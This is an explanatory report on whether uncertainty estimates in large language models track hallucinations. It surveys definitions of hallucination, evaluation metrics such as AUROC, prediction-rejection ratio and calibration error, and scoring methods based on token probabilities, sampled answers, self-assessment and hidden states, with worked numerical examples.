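# Do uncertainty estimates track hallucinations in large language models?

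## What would it mean for uncertainty to track hallucination?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Their answers read fluently whether or not anything supports them, and researchers call the unsupported statements hallucinations. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) mentions fabricated legal precedents, untrue facts in news articles and a risk to life in radiology.

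People rarely have time to check every answer a language model gives, so many systems attach an uncertainty score to each one. The score is based on the model's probabilities, its repeated answers, its internal activity or its own assessment, and it rises when the model seems less sure. A high score can trigger a refusal, a document search or a check by a person. These uses assume that hallucinated answers tend to get higher scores than supported ones. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 such scores and found that their association with hallucination varied widely and was often weak. Such findings depend on how researchers define hallucination and measure the association, and papers differ on both.

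### How a model produces an answer

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model takes the question, together with whatever it has written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities add up to one and form the next-token distribution. A decoding procedure picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the computation runs again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, which Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, write in essentially this form:

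$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the question and any text supplied with it, *y* is the answer, *T* is the number of tokens in the answer, and $y_{<t}$ is the answer's tokens before position *t*.

Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib. The right answer is the protein variant KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes answers G12D under identical instructions. Suppose that after "KRAS G12" the model gives a probability of 0.6 to "C", 0.3 to "D" and 0.1 to all other tokens combined (the numbers are invented). Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it writes "C" every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to these probabilities, so "D" turns up in about three answers out of ten. Temperature, a sampler setting, flattens or sharpens the distribution before the draw. Top-p sampling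 keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their probabilities total at least *p*; at *p* = 0.9 that leaves "C" and "D". Each draw depends on the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator.

The model assigns these probabilities to strings of tokens, not to facts. In an example from Liang and colleagues, "10 cents" and "$0.10" are different strings with the same meaning, and a model may split its probability between them. A string can therefore have a low probability just because the answer can be phrased in many ways. Methods for computing uncertainty scores handle this quite differently.

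### What counts as a hallucination

Suppose a model is given a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and it answers that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that a summarization researcher might call this answer a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher in open-domain question answering might not, because the answer is true.

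The disagreement over what counts as a hallucination developed as the word spread to new tasks. The word came into use in machine translation for output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to any content that the document did not support, even if it was true. Once models began to answer questions without a document, people also used it for factual errors in general. Liu and colleagues want every test to state what counts as true, how much of that the model could see, and which source prevails when two conflict.

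From here on, a hallucination means a statement that is not supported by the evidence the model should have relied on. The hallucination is intrinsic if that evidence is text supplied with the question, and extrinsic if it is knowledge the model should have from training.

For the intrinsic kind, the main collection of examples is *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a set of nearly 18,000 human-annotated model responses. The models had to answer questions from retrieved passages, summarize news articles, or describe a restaurant or bar from business data and reviews. According to one passage, 3D ultrasound gives the best pictures between weeks 24 and 30 of pregnancy, but a model answered weeks 20 to 32, which contradicts the passage. In other cases, a model adds that a restaurant accepts credit cards when the supplied data doesn't mention payment. Niu and colleagues label this a hallucination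 even though it may well be true, because models often get such details wrong from memory and their memory may be out of date. They give such statements an extra tag for content that may be true. Unsupported additions were much more common in their data than outright contradictions. The labels are not fully reliable, since two annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of the specific spans.

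In an example of extrinsic hallucination from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a user asks a model about Storyhouse, a bookstore in Hong Kong that does not exist. The model praises the store's unique collection of novels, although nothing in the training data can support a description of it.

Hallucination is different from factual error. Bang and colleagues imagine a model whose training data end in September 2023. Asked after the 2024 Paris games where the latest Summer Olympics were held, it answers Tokyo. The answer is wrong, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it is consistent with the training data. A true answer can also be a hallucination. If a model is given a document that places the 2024 games in Cape Town and is asked where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

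This changes what counts as a good uncertainty score. A low score on the Tokyo answer is wrong if the tester wants to catch false statements, but right if the tester wants to catch unsupported ones. The opposite is true for the Paris answer. Most tests have used correctness. Of the 159 papers on uncertainty methods that Liang and colleagues surveyed, 146 checked scores against correct answers and 11 checked them against support in a supplied text. Much of the published evidence on "hallucination detection" is therefore about wrong answers of every kind.

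The definition by training data is also hard to apply, because testers mostly cannot inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues assume that most advanced models have trained on Wikipedia, so they draw some questions from it and base the rest on things they made up. On the Wikipedia questions, an "extrinsic hallucination" is in practice a wrong answer about something the model has probably read. Bang and colleagues exempt any statement that some part of the training data supports, such as a popular misconception, but a tester with a Wikipedia answer key would mark the misconception as a hallucination.

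Older papers use "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" differently. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), an intrinsic hallucination misrepresents information in the document, and an extrinsic one adds information that cannot be inferred from it. The credit-card sentence would be extrinsic by that definition, but it is intrinsic by the one above because the supplied text was the evidence to use. The study found hallucinations in more than 70% of single-sentence summaries. Most were additions, and over 90% of the additions were erroneous. Models that started from pretrained parameters had the largest share of true additions, so these may matter more for newer systems. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls true additions factual hallucinations and says they could even improve summaries.

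### Uncertainty, confidence and hedging

If a model is asked the Sotorasib question ten times, it might answer G12C seven times and G12D three times. The spread of these answers is the model's uncertainty about the question, and it is the same whichever answer a user sees. Confidence applies to a single answer. The simplest measure of it is the share of samples that agree with that answer, which is 0.7 for G12C and 0.3 for G12D. *Generating with Confidence* (2023) writes uncertainty as *U(x)*, a function of the question alone, and confidence as *C(x, y)*, a function of the question and the answer. For a bell curve, the variance measures uncertainty, and a value's closeness to the mean measures confidence in that value.

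The difference matters for detection because a score of the form *U(x)* is the same for the right answer and the wrong one. It can identify risky questions but cannot distinguish G12C from G12D. *Generating with Confidence* reports that confidence was the more reliable guide to whether a given response was correct, and criticises earlier work for using *U(x)* for that purpose. According to *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024), a large part of the field treats uncertainty and lack of confidence as interchangeable. This report uses "uncertainty score" for both kinds of number, since researchers test both in the same way. As Liang and colleagues point out, there is no true value of a model's uncertainty against which to check a score, so every test compares the score with something else, such as a label that marks the answer as hallucinated or supported.

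A model can also indicate how certain it is in the text it writes. It may attach a percentage or a phrase such as "I am confident that", which is stated confidence. It may also decline to answer or warn that the answer could be wrong, which is expressed uncertainty. Either can disagree with the uncertainty score. For example, a model can write "certainly" in front of an answer that changes with every sample.

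Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that expressed uncertainty should never count as hallucination, because a reader who sees "I don't know" has been warned. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% of the papers defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and 23% treated detecting hallucinations as distinct from estimating uncertainty. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 said researchers should keep hallucination and uncertainty separate, but only four said their own work had done so.

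Kim and colleagues define hallucinations as confident errors, and they call a response confident when its wording expresses no doubt. Such a response can still have a low probability or vary from sample to sample, so an uncertainty score could detect it. The proposal is therefore not circular, and whether uncertainty tracks hallucination remains an open question as long as nobody uses the score itself to decide what is a hallucination. Below, "confident error" refers to a wrong or unsupported answer that receives a low uncertainty score.

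Two papers use "confabulation" in nearly opposite senses. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) use it for wrong answers that change arbitrarily with irrelevant details such as the random seed, as in their sotorasib example. They expressly exclude errors that a model makes consistently because its training data were wrong. Kim and colleagues (October 2026) use it for errors that survive every rephrasing, instruction and decoding setting they try. The sotorasib error would not qualify, since another sample gives the right answer. The two meanings overlap only when a model's answers change but are never right. Yarin Gal is an author of both papers, so readers can't infer the meaning from the research group. The sections below use other terms instead. An error is repeated if most or all samples of one question contain the same wrong answer. It is recoverable if any tested rephrasing produces the right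 answer, and persistent if none does.

### Ranking, rejection and calibration

Suppose we have six answers to six questions. Three are hallucinations, with uncertainty scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. The other three are supported, with scores of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3. Does the score track hallucination?

One way to decide is to pair each hallucinated answer with each supported one and count how often the hallucination has the higher score. There are nine pairs. The hallucination at 0.9 comes out higher in all three of its pairs. The one at 0.6 is above 0.4 and 0.3 but below 0.7. The one at 0.1 is below everything. That makes five correct pairs out of nine, or 0.56. This share is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve":

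$$\text{AUROC} = P(u_{\text{hallucinated}} > u_{\text{supported}})$$

where *u* is the score of a randomly chosen answer of each kind and a tie counts as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means that supported answers tend to get the higher scores.

The confident error at 0.1 is the main reason the AUROC is so low. Without it, five of the six remaining pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.83. An AUROC close to chance can therefore come from a score that is uninformative throughout, or from one that works on most hallucinations but fails badly on one kind.

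AUROC also doesn't depend on how common hallucinations are. If one answer in a hundred is a hallucination, a score with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms. Agnimo and colleagues therefore also report the area under the precision–recall curve, where precision is the fraction of flagged answers that are errors.

A system that declines to answer when the score is high needs something more specific, namely that the answers it keeps get better. Sort the answers by uncertainty, reject the most uncertain one, and note the average quality of the rest; then reject the next, and so on. The result is a curve of quality against the share rejected. The prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR, compares the area under this curve with the areas for two other ways of rejecting. Agnimo and colleagues write it as

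$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{U} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

where *U* stands for rejection by uncertainty score, "random" for rejection by lot, and "oracle" for an ideal procedure that always removes the worst answers first. A PRR of 1 matches the oracle and 0 is no better than chance. For a negative value, *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020), an early source for the measure, has the word "perverse".

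Give each supported answer among the six a quality of 1 and each hallucinated one a quality of 0. The supported share starts at 1/2 and, with each rejection, moves to 3/5, 2/4, 2/3, 1/2 and finally 0, because the confident error at 0.1 is the last answer left. Random rejection would keep the share at 1/2 on average, and the oracle would raise it to 1 after three rejections. Summed over zero to five rejections, these shares give a PRR of −0.13. The same score therefore ranks these answers slightly better than chance but does worse than random rejection. Without the confident error, the PRR is 0.75.

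PRR depends on how much of the rejection curve is counted. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) computes it over only the first half of the rejections, reasonably arguing that few real applications could refuse more than half of all requests. With that cutoff, the PRR of the six answers is +0.31. Agnimo and colleagues use the whole range, so PRR values from the two papers are not comparable. An advantage of PRR over AUROC is that it can use a graded measure of quality, such as the degree to which a document supports a summary. Farquhar and colleagues use the area under the accuracy curve itself. Because this area is not compared with random rejection, it rises whenever the model answers better, even if its uncertainty estimates are no better.

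Calibration concerns the values of the numbers and not their order. A model is well calibrated if the answers to which it gives 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap in each:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

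Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin *m*, *n* is the total number of answers, acc is the share of answers in the bin that are right (in the example, the share with support), and conf is the bin's average confidence. The best possible value is zero.

If we treat one minus the uncertainty score as the confidence and split the answers into two bins at 0.5, the lower bin has an average confidence of 0.27, and one in three of its answers has support. The upper bin has an average confidence of 0.73, and two in three of its answers have support. The ECE is 0.07, which looks excellent even though the score ranks answers barely better than chance. With ten bins, each answer falls in a separate bin and the ECE rises to 0.47. Six answers are far too few for a real calibration test, but the ECE depends on the choice of bins in large samples too.

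Confidence scores can be well calibrated without ranking supported answers above hallucinated ones. If all six answers get a confidence of 0.5, the ECE is zero because half of them have support, but the AUROC is only 0.5. Liang and colleagues note this case in general form. Scores can also rank the answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If every supported answer gets a confidence of 0.99 and every hallucinated one gets 0.95, the AUROC is 1, but the average confidence is 0.97 when only half the answers have support, and the ECE with ten bins is 0.47.

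The second fault is much easier to repair than the first. With enough labelled answers, a developer can convert the scores to more realistic probabilities without changing their order, but no conversion will sort answers that all have the same score. Many uncertainty scores are not probabilities, so ECE does not apply to them until they are converted. Agnimo and colleagues avoid this problem with a rank-calibration error, which checks whether expected quality falls steadily as the score rises, whatever the score's scale. Most researchers look only at the order. Of the 146 papers in Liang and colleagues' survey that tested scores against correctness, 81 reported only ranking measures.

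## How are uncertainty scores computed?

Researchers call an uncertainty score black-box if it needs only the model's text output and white-box if it needs the model's internals. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, can read all of its internal computations, but customers of a commercial model often get only the text. Researchers disagree about how to classify scores that use token probabilities, which some commercial services provide. Agnimo and colleagues count these scores as white-box, while Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, call them gray-box.

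The sotorasib question can illustrate most of the scores. The model now writes "KRAS G12" with certainty. The correct next letter, "C", again has a probability of 0.6 and "D" has 0.3, while "V" has the remaining 0.1.

### Token probabilities

The most direct score uses the probability of the answer itself. Because a product of many probabilities soon becomes tiny, programs add up negative logarithms instead:

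$$U_{\text{NLL}}(x, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The negative logarithm of the sequence's probability is zero if every token had probability 1, and it has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, G12C scores 0.51 and G12D scores 1.20. Agnimo and colleagues list this score as "maximum sequence probability", although they compute the negative logarithm.

The sum grows with length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 5 tokens scores 0.53 and an answer of 100 tokens scores 10.5, although the model was no less sure of any single word. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over the tokens before undoing the logarithm:

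$$\text{Perplexity}(x, y) = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Bigr)$$

Perplexity is 1.11 for both answers. Agnimo and colleagues leave out the exponential, which gives 0.105 for both and ranks answers in the same order. Whether adjusting for length works better depends partly on whether long answers contain more errors, and a link between length and errors can distort tests of the scores.

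Averaging can also hide a single doubtful word. If 99 tokens in a 100-token answer have a probability of 0.99 and one, a wrong date, has 0.05, the average negative log-probability is 0.040. A second answer, whose 100 tokens all have a probability of 0.95, averages 0.051 and therefore looks less certain. It also looks less certain if the values are summed, which gives 3.99 for the first answer and 5.13 for the second. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) mentions an alternative that uses the largest negative log-probability in the answer. This is 3.00 for the answer with the wrong date and 0.05 for the other, but an unusual adjective would raise it just as much. TokenSAR tries to separate the two cases by giving more weight to tokens that matter more to the answer's meaning. It deletes each token in turn and uses a similarity model to measure how much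 the meaning changes.

These scores use only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. Token entropy also takes in the alternatives. At each position it sums over the whole vocabulary *V*, and the mean over all positions is the score:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The entropy at the position after "KRAS G12" is 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms). This value is the same whether the model writes "C" or "D" next, and it shows only that several options had substantial probability.

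Those options may all mean the same thing. If a model gives 0.5 to "big", 0.4 to "large" and 0.1 to "small", the entropy is 0.94 nats, slightly more than for the drug target, even though nine tenths of the probability supports one meaning. Claim-conditioned probability, or CCP, is a way round this. It relies on a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small classifier that takes two texts and estimates whether one entails the other, contradicts it, or does neither. In the version that Agnimo and colleagues ran, the program takes the ten most probable tokens at each position and has the NLI model compare each with the token in the answer. It keeps those that entail the written token ($\mathcal{E}_t$) or contradict it ($\mathcal{C}_t$), discards the neutral ones, and computes

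$$\text{CCP}_t = \frac{\sum_{a \in \mathcal{E}_t} p(a \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_{a \in \mathcal{E}_t \cup \mathcal{C}_t} p(a \mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad U_{\text{CCP}} = -\prod_{t=1}^{T} \text{CCP}_t$$

The written token counts as entailing if it is among the ten. It may not be if the answer was supplied rather than generated, in which case the program compares the alternatives with a different token. "Big" gets 0.9 and "C" gets 0.6, so the drug target now scores as the more doubtful of the two. Because the product covers all positions, a single position where much of the probability is on alternatives that contradict the text can push the score up towards zero, its maximum.

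CCP's accuracy depends on the NLI model's classifications, and this version gives the NLI model isolated tokens rather than complete sentences. If the NLI model classified "D" and "V" as merely unrelated to "C", the program would drop both, and the position would get a CCP of 1, which indicates no uncertainty.

Pointwise mutual information addresses another kind of failure. An answer can be probable simply because it is a common phrase, whatever the question was. The program therefore computes each token's log-probability twice, with the prompt and without it, and averages the difference:

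$$U_{\text{PMI}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\bigr]$$

If the prompt did not change how likely the answer was, the score is close to zero, which counts as uncertain. If the prompt made the answer more likely, the score is clearly negative, which indicates less uncertainty. In principle, the score can therefore detect answers that ignore a supplied document. An answer that misstates the document can still get a low score, because the document influenced it.

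All these scores take little compute. Bouchard and Chauhan point out that they require no further generation, though many commercial interfaces withhold the probabilities. PMI takes one more pass through the model, and CCP and TokenSAR need an auxiliary model. If the model's weights are open, the scores can also be computed for existing answers. RAGTruth contains annotated answers but no probabilities, so Agnimo and colleagues fed each answer back through the model that had written it and recorded the probability of every token.

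These methods give a wrong answer a high uncertainty score only if the model assigned a low probability to some of the answer's tokens or a substantial probability to alternatives. If the model had given "D" a probability of 0.99, G12D would have received a low uncertainty score from negative log-probability, token entropy and CCP.

### Sampled answers

A program can ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers, rather than examine the words of one answer. Agnimo and colleagues drew ten answers per question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Monte Carlo sequence entropy, a simple score, is the average negative log-probability of the ten answers. It rises when the answers are long and when the model can phrase the same answer in many ways.

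Semantic entropy, the score that Farquhar and colleagues used for their confabulations, removes differences of wording first. An NLI model compares every pair of sampled answers in both directions, and two answers go into the same group if each entails the other. Both directions are necessary. "She moved to Paris in 1920" entails "She moved to Paris", but the shorter sentence doesn't entail the longer one, so they form separate groups. The score is the entropy over the groups:

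$$U_{\text{SE}}(x) = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} P(C_m) \log P(C_m)$$

In the equal-weight version, which Bouchard and Chauhan use, $P(C_m)$ is simply the share of samples in group $C_m$. If ten samples contain G12C six times, G12D three times and G12V once, then

$$U_{\text{SE}} = -(0.6\log 0.6 + 0.3\log 0.3 + 0.1\log 0.1) \approx 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

This equals the token entropy because the three letters have different meanings. If the ten answers were instead five "big", four "large" and one "small", the token entropy would be 0.94. The semantic entropy would be only 0.33, because "big" and "large" mean the same thing and would form one group of nine. The maximum for ten samples is 2.30, when all ten differ in meaning. Bouchard and Chauhan divide the semantic entropy by this maximum and subtract the result from one, which turns 0.90 into a confidence of 0.61.

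If all ten samples give the wrong answer G12D, they form one group and the entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers. Semantic entropy therefore cannot flag an error that the model repeats in every sample, however many samples one draws.

Another version weights each sample by its probability. Agnimo and colleagues add up the probabilities of the samples in each group and rescale the totals to sum to one. In the example, the six G12C answers contribute 0.6 each, the three G12D answers 0.3 each and the G12V answer 0.1. The weights become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the entropy drops from 0.90 to 0.59. This method counts probability twice, because a more probable answer appears in more samples and each of those samples also has more weight. The score also depends on wording again, because a long sentence has a lower probability than a short one with the same meaning. Papers call both versions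 semantic entropy.

Both versions are also estimated from a few samples. A meaning with a true probability of 5% will be missing from a set of ten samples about 60% of the time. Liang and colleagues report that McCabe and colleagues (2026) found that both versions underestimate the true value and proposed a correction.

Grouping forces a yes-or-no decision on every pair of answers. Graph scores keep the degrees of similarity. Each sample becomes a point, and the weight $W_{ij}$ of the line between two points is the NLI model's probability that the answers entail each other, or one minus its probability that they contradict. Adding up the weights at point *j* gives its degree $D_{jj}$. With *m* samples, a score for the question and a confidence for a single answer follow directly:

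$$U_{\text{Deg}}(x) = \frac{\operatorname{trace}(mI - D)}{m^2}, \qquad C_{\text{Deg}}(x, y_j) = \frac{D_{jj}}{m}$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Suppose the weights are 1 within a group, including each sample's link to itself, and 0 between groups. The split of 6, 3 and 1 then gives an uncertainty of 0.54, the probability that two samples drawn at random with replacement disagree. The confidence in an answer is the share of samples that agree with it, which is 0.6 for G12C and 0.3 for G12D.

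Eccentricity measures how far the answers lie from their common centre. The program builds the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that describes which points hang together:

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}$$

It takes the *k* eigenvectors of *L* with the smallest eigenvalues and uses their entries as coordinates, so that sample *j* gets a position $v_j$. Similar answers end up close together. Subtracting the average position gives

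$$U_{\text{Ecc}}(x) = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{m} \lVert v_j - \bar{v} \rVert^2}, \qquad C_{\text{Ecc}}(x, y_j) = -\lVert v_j - \bar{v} \rVert$$

With one eigenvector per group, a G12C answer lies 0.26 from the centre, a G12D answer 0.48 and the lone G12V answer 0.95. The overall score for the question is 1.41. When the groups are fully separate, as here, this score depends only on the number of groups, so a nine-to-one split scores the same as a five-to-five split. Real NLI scores rarely separate answers this clearly. A related score adds up $\max(0, 1-\lambda_k)$ over the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of *L* to give a soft count of meanings, which is exactly 3 here.

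Some scores use both probabilities and samples. CoCoA, in the form Kang and colleagues give, multiplies one minus the answer's probability by the answer's average dissimilarity to the samples. The table compares CoCoA with the other scores, assuming the NLI model treats the three letters as contradicting one another.

| Score (higher = less sure) | G12C, right | G12D, wrong | G12D, repeated error with probability 1 |
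|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability | 0.51 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | −0.60 | −0.30 | −1 |
| Token entropy at the last letter | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Semantic entropy, equal weights | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Degree score for the question | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Eccentricity, distance of the answer | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0 |
| CoCoA | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0 |

Only the scores that depend on the particular answer are higher for G12D than for G12C, and only because the right answer is also more probable. If "D" had a probability of 0.6 and "C" 0.3, these scores would be lower for the wrong answer. Every score in the table takes its lowest possible value for the repeated error, and multiplying two of them, as CoCoA does, doesn't change this.

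Self-Detection, another method in Kang and colleagues' survey, paraphrases the question five times, groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. An error that recurs under one wording but not under others therefore raises the score, while an error that persists across all of them does not.

Sampling takes much more computation than reading probabilities. With ten samples, the model has to generate ten more answers, and comparing every pair in both directions takes 90 NLI predictions per question. But equal-weight semantic entropy and the graph scores need only the text of the answers, so they work with commercial models that return nothing else.

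### Asking the model

A program can also ask the model to judge its own answer. For P(True), it shows the model the question together with the answer and asks whether the answer is correct. The score is based on the probability that the model gives to the token "True" as its reply:

$$U_{\text{P(True)}}(x, y) = 1 - p(\text{True} \mid x, y, \text{follow-up question})$$

This method takes one short extra step. It needs a token probability, although Kang and colleagues list it as black-box. A developer without access to that probability would have to ask the model the same question repeatedly and count the replies.

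Stated confidence requires only the model's text output. For instance, a prompt can ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The procedure doesn't tie this number to the probabilities behind the answer, and a model can learn during training to give high numbers regardless of those probabilities. Developers can also train a model to state numbers that match the probabilities better, and Liang and colleagues list several methods for this that use fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

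Self-assessment can in principle catch an error repeated across samples, since judging a finished answer is a different task from producing one. BSDetector asks the model to rate its answer as correct, incorrect or not sure, converts the rating to 1, 0 or 0.5, and averages it with a score for the answer's agreement with other samples. If ten samples all contain G12D, agreement alone gives full confidence. If the model then rates the answer as incorrect, an equally weighted average lowers confidence to 0.5. But a model that learned a false claim in training may well rate it as correct, and Kang and colleagues warn that self-checking can inherit the model's biases.

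Some systems have a different model judge the answer, as Bouchard and Chauhan do in part of their toolkit. This may catch more errors, but the score reflects the judge's assessment rather than the uncertainty of the model that wrote the answer.

### Internal signals

Inside the model, each token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that the network updates layer by layer. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The last hidden state determines the next-token distribution. Scores based on these internal values require full access to the model.

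For every token, an attention head distributes weights that add up to one over that token and the tokens before it. The attention score in LLM-Check uses only the weight each token places on itself. Writing $A^{jj}$ for that weight at token *j*, the contribution of one head is

$$-\log\det A = -\sum_{j} \log A^{jj}$$

No token can attend to later ones, so the table of weights is triangular and the sum equals its log-determinant. The program adds the contributions of all heads in the selected layers. Like negative log-probability, this score is a sum, so it grows with length. If every weight is 0.1, a head contributes 11.5 over 5 tokens and 230 over 100. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that this may be why the score correlated with token count in their data.

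RAUQ combines attention with token probabilities, on the idea that doubt about one word should carry over to words that depend on it. The confidence *c* in each token after the first is a mixture:

$$c_i = \alpha\, p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + (1 - \alpha)\, a_{i,i-1}\, c_{i-1}$$

Here $a_{i,i-1}$ is the attention that token *i* pays to the previous token in a selected head, and $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, the attention is 0.8 and the current token has a probability of 0.9. If the confidence in the previous token was 0.9, the new confidence is 0.81, and if it was only 0.2, the new confidence is 0.53. A layer's score is the average negative logarithm of these confidence values, and the answer's score is the highest layer score. Plain token probabilities can miss an invented name if its first syllable has a low probability but the later ones follow easily from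 it. RAUQ carries some of the low confidence in the first syllable over to the later ones.

Lookback Lens is meant for answers from supplied text. For each head it computes the share of attention that goes to the supplied text rather than to the answer so far:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{A(\text{context})}{A(\text{context}) + A(\text{new})}$$

where the two terms are average attention weights per token. A classifier, which needs labelled examples of supported and hallucinated passages, learns which heads' ratios matter. This can register an answer that the model wrote largely without consulting the document. The ratio says less about a model that attends to the right passage and misreads it.

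INSIDE measures the spread of hidden states. It samples several answers, takes the middle-layer hidden state at the last token of each, and computes the covariance matrix of these states. The score is the average logarithm of the matrix's eigenvalues, after adding a small constant to keep them above zero. The score rises as the states spread out. INSIDE requires as much sampling as semantic entropy but doesn't need an NLI model. If the sampled answers are identical, as often happens with single-letter multiple-choice replies, the states are nearly identical too and the score stays low.

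Distance scores compare a hidden state with a collection of earlier ones. The program runs the model on a reference set of texts and summarises their hidden states by a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. For a new hidden state *h*, it computes the Mahalanobis distance (here in squared form):

$$\text{MD}(h) = (h - \mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)$$

Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to differences in directions where the reference states vary little. The score can detect inputs or answers unlike anything in the reference set, but many hallucinations are not unusual in that sense. As Agnimo and colleagues point out, they are still ordinary outputs of the same model, and a fluent invented biography may closely resemble a true one.

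Trained probes make no assumption about what a hallucination looks like inside the model. A developer collects answers with labels, records the hidden state for each, and fits a small classifier to predict the label. The simplest kind computes

$$F(h) = \sigma(w^{\top} h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and *w* and *b* come from training. SAPLMA uses a small neural network instead and learns from true and false sentences on several topics. Semantic entropy probes learn to predict whether sampling would have produced a high semantic entropy. They need no correctness labels, and once trained they need no samples either. On the other hand, they inherit the blind spot of semantic entropy, since their training labels count a repeated error as certain.

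A probe trained on correctness labels does not have this built-in limit. It could flag a repeated error if the hidden state differs from that of a right answer. However, it predicts error directly, and can use features that have little to do with doubt, such as the topic of the question. Kang and colleagues describe trained scores in general as hard to transfer to other subjects and models.

### Four observation points

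The families overlap. P(True) is a self-assessment but consists of a token probability, and INSIDE combines sampling with hidden states. Liang and colleagues propose classifying scores by which of four successive points in the model's computation they measure.

Uncertainty scores use quantities from different stages of a model's computation. The earliest are component updates, the vectors that individual attention heads and feed-forward networks add to the hidden state. The attention score, RAUQ and Lookback Lens fall in this group because they use attention weights, which help determine the attention heads' updates. INSIDE, Mahalanobis distance and probes use the hidden states, which come next. The model then converts its final hidden state into token probabilities. Negative log-probability, token entropy, CCP and P(True) use these probabilities. Semantic entropy, the graph scores and stated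 confidence depend on the meanings of the model's answers, which come last.

Liang and colleagues argue that every step in computing an uncertainty score discards information. A hidden state is a sum of updates, and different updates can have the same sum, just as 3 + 4 and 5 + 2 both make 7. The conversion to token probabilities first rescales the hidden state, so two states that differ only in overall size produce the same probabilities. Grouping answers by meaning discards differences in wording. Each result is therefore determined by the one before it but can't be used to recover it.

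If two cases look identical at one stage of the computation, no score computed at that stage or later can separate them. Semantic entropy measures how much the meanings of sampled answers vary, so it gives ten identical right answers the same score as ten identical wrong ones, even though the model's hidden states may differ between the two cases. Semantic entropy also deliberately discards wording, which is harmless if wording is unrelated to the errors a tester wants to catch.

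The argument is about what information is present, but Liang and colleagues note that a score may be unable to use it. A hidden state contains much that is irrelevant to whether an answer is right, and extracting the relevant part usually requires labelled data. In their survey, 34 of the 41 hidden-state methods and 25 of the 28 component methods estimate something defined at a later point, mostly with a fitted model. The ordering also assumes that both observations cover the same computation. The spread of meanings depends on token probabilities across many possible answers, so the hidden state at a single position cannot simply replace ten samples.

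One study trained probes to predict whether answers were correct, to measure how much usable information each source adds. The first probe used features of sampled meanings, and later probes added token probabilities, then hidden states, then component updates. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, the AUROC rose from 0.871 to 0.884, 0.908 and 0.910 with these additions. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, it rose from 0.922 to 0.929 and 0.965, then fell to 0.960 with component updates. On multiple-choice questions, the AUROC varied by at most 0.011 across the probes for each of the three models. Since each probe kept all the earlier features, the gains measure what hidden states and updates add to 20 sampled answers, not how well they would predict correctness without those answers.

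## Why was uncertainty expected to reveal hallucination?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

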